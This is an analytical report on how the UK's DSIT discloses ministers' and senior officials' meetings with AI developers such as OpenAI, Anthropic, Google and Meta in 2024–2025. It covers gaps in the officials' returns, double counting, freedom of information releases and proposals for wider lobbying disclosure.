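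## Officials' returns compared with ministers' returns

DSIT's ministers reported far more contact with AI developers than its senior officials did. The comparison covers every minister and official in the meetings files for October 2024 to March 2025 and July to December 2025. At least one of the nine developers appears in 72 of the ministers' rows and 27 of the officials'. OpenAI appears in eight of the ministers' rows and none of the officials'.

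### What ministers have to report

The ministers' meetings files cover everyone with a ministerial post in the department, while the officials' files leave out most directors. Both come out quarterly and have the same four columns. Special advisers have much lighter disclosure duties, and DSIT published only their meetings with senior media figures. If an adviser met an AI company alone, the meeting would not appear in any of the files.

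The rules on hospitality differ more. Keir Starmer's November 2024 Ministerial Code provided for a central register of ministers' gifts and hospitality, published monthly with their values. DSIT lists no separate gifts or hospitality files for ministers after July to September 2024, which is consistent with that change. It continued to publish officials' hospitality in quarterly files, without values.

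Under the code, a private secretary or another official is also expected to attend when a minister discusses government business. Most of these officials are too junior to report meetings. Civil servants can therefore attend a minister's meeting with a company without the meeting appearing in the officials' file.

### Four quarters side by side

In the table, the first number in each cell counts rows that name the developer alone, and the second counts rows that name it alongside other organisations. The last line counts each row once, however many developers it names.

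| Developer | Oct–Dec 2024, ministers | Oct–Dec 2024, officials | Jan–Mar 2025, ministers | Jan–Mar 2025, officials | Jul–Sep 2025, ministers | Jul–Sep 2025, officials | Oct–Dec 2025, ministers | Oct–Dec 2025, officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 + 1 | 0 | 2 + 1 | 0 | 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 4 + 0 | 0 | 1 + 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 1 + 5 | 4 + 2 | 5 + 5 | 0 + 2 | 1 + 2 | 0 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 0 |
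| Microsoft | 3 + 1 | 2 + 1 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 | 2 + 0 | 3 + 1 | 0 |
| Meta | 3 + 1 | 0 + 1 | 1 + 2 | 0 | 3 + 2 | 3 + 0 | 3 + 1 | 0 |
| Amazon | 2 + 1 | 2 + 1 | 3 + 1 | 2 + 0 | 1 + 1 | 2 + 0 | 4 + 1 | 0 + 1 |
| Cohere | 0 | 0 | 2 + 0 | 0 | 1 + 2 | 0 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 1 + 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All rows | 12 + 7 | 9 + 2 | 18 + 5 | 3 + 3 | 9 + 5 | 7 + 1 | 13 + 3 | 1 + 1 |

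xAI does not appear in either set. The figures for Google are minimums for ministers too. Three of the Google rows count only because the purpose column mentions the company, and another seven ministers' rows have no counterparty in the text copies.

The gap between ministers' and officials' returns varies greatly by company. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are listed alone in a total of 28 rows in the ministers' files and 14 in the officials'. OpenAI and Anthropic have a combined total of 11 such rows in the ministers' files and one in the officials'. The larger companies also deal with DSIT about telecoms, online safety and cloud services, which gives several directors general a reason to meet them. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have dealt with ministers, or with officials too junior to appear in the returns.

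A row that names one company does not always record a one-to-one meeting. DSIT (2026) lists ten rows for 26 November 2025 under Liz Kendall, who had replaced Peter Kyle as technology secretary that September. All ten give the purpose as "Discuss industry reaction post Budget announcement", and the software firm Sage appears twice. Microsoft and Amazon each have a row, but the rows could record short separate calls or a single group call.

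Searches for company names miss some other rows. In its ministers' file for October to December 2024, DSIT (2025) misspelled Anthropic as "Anthopi" in one of the company's two rows. The row for a roundtable on 10 December lists 11 people but no organisations, although one of them, Nicola Mendelsohn, was a senior executive at Meta. The table leaves out the roundtable row.

January to March 2025 was the busiest of the four quarters for ministers. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025) counted 15 meetings between Kyle and seven US companies, the six largest developers in the table plus the chip designer Nvidia. The ministers' returns also have 15 rows that name only those companies, counting two where Google appears only in the purpose column. The officials' file for the same quarter has six rows that involve a developer, and three of those are roundtables or briefings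 with other organisations.

### The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

Kyle's entries for that quarter include four involving Anthropic. DSIT (2025) recorded a meeting on 6 January about the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and one on 10 February with Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, about "the upcoming MoU". Kyle signed that memorandum of understanding on 13 February and met the company again on 21 March to discuss regulation and public services.

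Anthropic does not appear in the officials' file for these three months. The file has no entries for Emran Mian between 7 and 14 February, the week of the Amodei meeting and the signing, and Emily Middleton's meetings for the quarter are missing.

Middleton's meeting with Anthropic on 12 December 2024 may have been part of the preparations for the agreement. It was about AI agents in public services and took place nine weeks before the signing. The agreement was about using the company's Claude models to improve public services. Kyle met Anthropic eight days after Middleton did. Middleton's entry for her meeting does not mention an agreement.

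The officials' returns show no identifiable contact with OpenAI. DSIT (2025) listed an "MoU signing" between Kyle and the company on 21 July 2025. Kyle also met OpenAI in February and March, and at a copyright roundtable five days before the signing. The officials' file has an entry for Mian on the day of the signing about a "Government and industry AI skills partnership", but the text copy names no counterparty. The counterparty is unlikely to be OpenAI, because the company's name was preserved in copying elsewhere.

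A third developer, Cohere, had also signed a memorandum. Kyle met the company on 1 July 2025 to discuss progress since the signing, but Cohere appears in the officials' files only once, at the founders' roundtable that September. These files are a poor guide to who worked on any of the three agreements.

Ministers' entries are sometimes no more informative than officials' entries. DSIT gave the purpose of Kyle's meeting with Anthropic on 30 July 2025 as "Meeting to discuss AI."

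### The American trip of October 2024

Mian reported no meetings for his trip to Seattle and San Francisco with Kyle in October 2024. Kyle reported several, three of which involved AI developers:

- On 23 October he met Amazon, Microsoft and the Allen Institute.
- On 24 October he met Google, Meta, Apple, OpenAI and the start-up investor Y Combinator.
- On 25 October he met Anthropic, Nvidia and the University of California, Berkeley.

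In all three rows, DSIT gave the purpose as discussing the tech and AI sectors in the UK, including regulation and investment. Mian may have missed some of these meetings, but the stated reason for his trip was to attend meetings like these. DSIT therefore probably left up to three rows out of the officials' file. Together, the three rows would have included six of the nine developers.

This matters most for OpenAI, because if Mian attended the meeting on 24 October, the company met one of DSIT's most senior officials at least once after it last appeared in the officials' files.

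### One meeting in two files

Adding the two sets together counts some meetings twice, because they appear in both. For 9 July 2024, four days after Labour took office, DSIT listed Kyle's meetings with Apple, Amazon and Meta, with a name missing from the text copy between Apple and Amazon. Mian's entries for that day list the same companies in the same order, with the same gap. Both men also have an entry for Microsoft on 10 September.

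The matching order on 9 July makes joint meetings likely, but this cannot be confirmed because the files do not give times, places or the names of other people from the department. Kyle's stated purpose for the July meetings was to discuss priorities "across tech and online safety", and Mian's was "Stakeholder engagement", neither of which shows whether the meetings were joint. The evidence for a joint meeting with Microsoft in September is weaker, since a large company could easily see a minister and an official separately on one day.

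The lists of participants sometimes show that officials and ministers reported the same meeting. On 14 August 2024 Kyle and Feryal Clark, the minister for AI, each reported a roundtable on AI regulation with the same long list of organisations. Mian's entry for that day lists seven organisations, all of which are on the ministers' list, so the three entries almost certainly record one event. The ministers' list includes Anthropic and Mian's does not, so the officials' files probably undercount contact with Anthropic here too.

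Entries for the same meeting can also differ within the ministers' file. Clark and Chris Bryant both reported two roundtables on copyright on 17 September 2024, one with technology companies and one with the creative industries. Clark's entry lists OpenAI with the technology companies, but Bryant's lists it with the musicians and publishers, probably because someone split a combined list in the wrong place.

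For the four quarters in the table, the effect of double counting is modest. Eight of the officials' 27 rows share a developer and a date with a minister's row. Three of the eight are very probably the same meeting:

- David Smith and Patrick Vallance, the science minister, both listed a roundtable on mathematics with Google and nearly the same other participants on 6 February 2025.
- Mian and Kendall both listed Meta on 17 September 2025, with the same wording in the purpose column.
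- Mian and Kanishka Narayan, who had taken over as AI minister, both listed the founders' roundtable with Cohere on 19 September 2025.

Another three entries could record the same meetings as ministers' entries. Sarah Connolly listed meetings with Meta and Amazon on the day Kendall met them, and Mian met Google Cloud's chief operating officer on the day Liz Lloyd, another minister, had an introductory meeting with Google Cloud. The remaining two matches are probably coincidences. In one, Connolly discussed data centres with Google on 24 October 2024, while Kyle was meeting the company in America.

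So a combined total of 99 rows would count between three and six meetings twice. DSIT could have removed most of the doubt by adding a few words to its descriptions. It described one of Connolly's rows as "Meeting with SoS", meaning the secretary of state, and another as attendance at a meeting between Bryant and the regulator Ofcom. Both match rows in the ministers' file. DSIT did not identify a minister's meeting in this way in any row naming an AI developer.

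### What freedom of information requests add

Papers released under the Freedom of Information Act can show who attended a meeting. In October 2024 DSIT answered a request about Amazon by publishing readouts (officials' notes) of meetings on 9 July and 3 September, which it said included the full list of attendees. The July readout could therefore show whether Mian was with Kyle, although DSIT withheld some personal data. The release also shows that the chancellor attended the September meeting, but Kyle's row does not list the chancellor.

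The agendas differ from the published purposes. The ministers' file lists both meetings as introductory discussions of the government's priorities for technology and online safety, with competition added for September. Both agendas included data-centre investment and the public sector's use of cloud services. Amazon sells cloud services to government, so the cloud item concerned its own business with the state. For the September meeting, officials also prepared a list of subjects Amazon might raise, including investigations by the competition regulator and "Frontier AI Safety Legislation".

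A later request covered Kyle's meetings with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the Competition and Markets Authority, and the August roundtable. The requester had found all five in the published returns. DSIT took from 8 April to 5 June 2025 to reply. DSIT's *FOI2025-00300* lists briefings and readouts for the meetings with Microsoft and with Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs. These readouts might show whether Mian attended. The only document listed for the roundtable is a briefing, which cannot prove who came because officials write briefings beforehand. The reply also mentions a briefing for the Amazon meeting, as annex A, but the list of published documents starts at annex B.

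DSIT withheld parts of these papers on grounds including national security, international relations, commercial interests and the development of policy. It argued that companies and officials needed a "safe space" while AI policy was still being developed, and that social media platforms shared commercial details expecting them to stay private.

Documents obtained by the news site Tech.eu give more detail about contact with the AI laboratories. Its article *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* reported that Anthropic had asked to meet both Kyle and the prime minister. Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, attended the January and March meetings. Kyle and Anthropic discussed the energy needs of AI and the future of international AI summits, and Kyle explained why the government had renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. None of this is in the ministers' file.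 The file also omits a request Kyle made on 10 February to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a further discussion of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match humans at any task).

According to the same documents, Matt Clifford, the government's AI adviser, attended Kyle's meetings with OpenAI, DeepMind and two other companies or groups of companies in February. The officials' files do not list him as a participant, but the ministers' file lists him in September 2025 as an outsider whom Narayan met "to discuss UK AI priorities". Tech.eu did not mention any senior DSIT official at the February meetings, but this is weak evidence that none attended, because the documents were redacted.

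All of these releases concern ministers' meetings, and none covers a meeting that officials held alone with an AI company. Requesters tend to start with a meeting listed in the published returns, and the description "Stakeholder engagement" gives them little reason to choose one of Mian's. The seven entries for 17 July 2024 would be good candidates for a request, because they are dated, most name a company, and the ministers' file lists no meeting with an AI developer that day. Meetings missing from the returns are much harder to request.

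### Proposals for wider disclosure

The Committee on Standards in Public Life proposed including all directors, which would probably have done more than any other change to show officials' contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. The government rejected the proposal because it expected lobbyists to approach other posts. That expectation fits Microsoft and Amazon better than the AI laboratories. The listed subjects of Kyle's meeting with Anthropic on 5 August 2024 included the work of the AI Security Institute, under its earlier name. Ollie Ilott, who ran the institute, was still a director at the time.

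Fuller descriptions would help with the meetings that departments already report. The government's best argument against them, which DSIT made to requesters, is that companies and officials will speak less frankly if they expect publication. This is a reasonable argument for withholding advice or a company's investment plans, but a much weaker one for withholding the subject of a meeting. DSIT released both Amazon agendas within a month of being asked, so it evidently did not think that naming data centres and cloud services would do harm.

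Another proposal is a broader register of lobbyists. Under the Lobbying Act of 2014, only consultants who lobby for clients have to register, and only if they contact ministers or permanent secretaries. Jack Clark does not have to register, because he works for the company he represents. A consultant who approached Mian when he was a director general would not have had to register either, though the same approach would have counted once Mian became permanent secretary.

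When the act went through Parliament, the government defended the exemption for companies' own staff by pointing to the meetings that departments already publish. That defence partly holds for DSIT's ministers, whose returns show repeated meetings with OpenAI and Anthropic. It is much less convincing for officials, whose returns omit the most likely meetings of the October 2024 trip and contain nothing on the negotiation of three agreements with AI developers.
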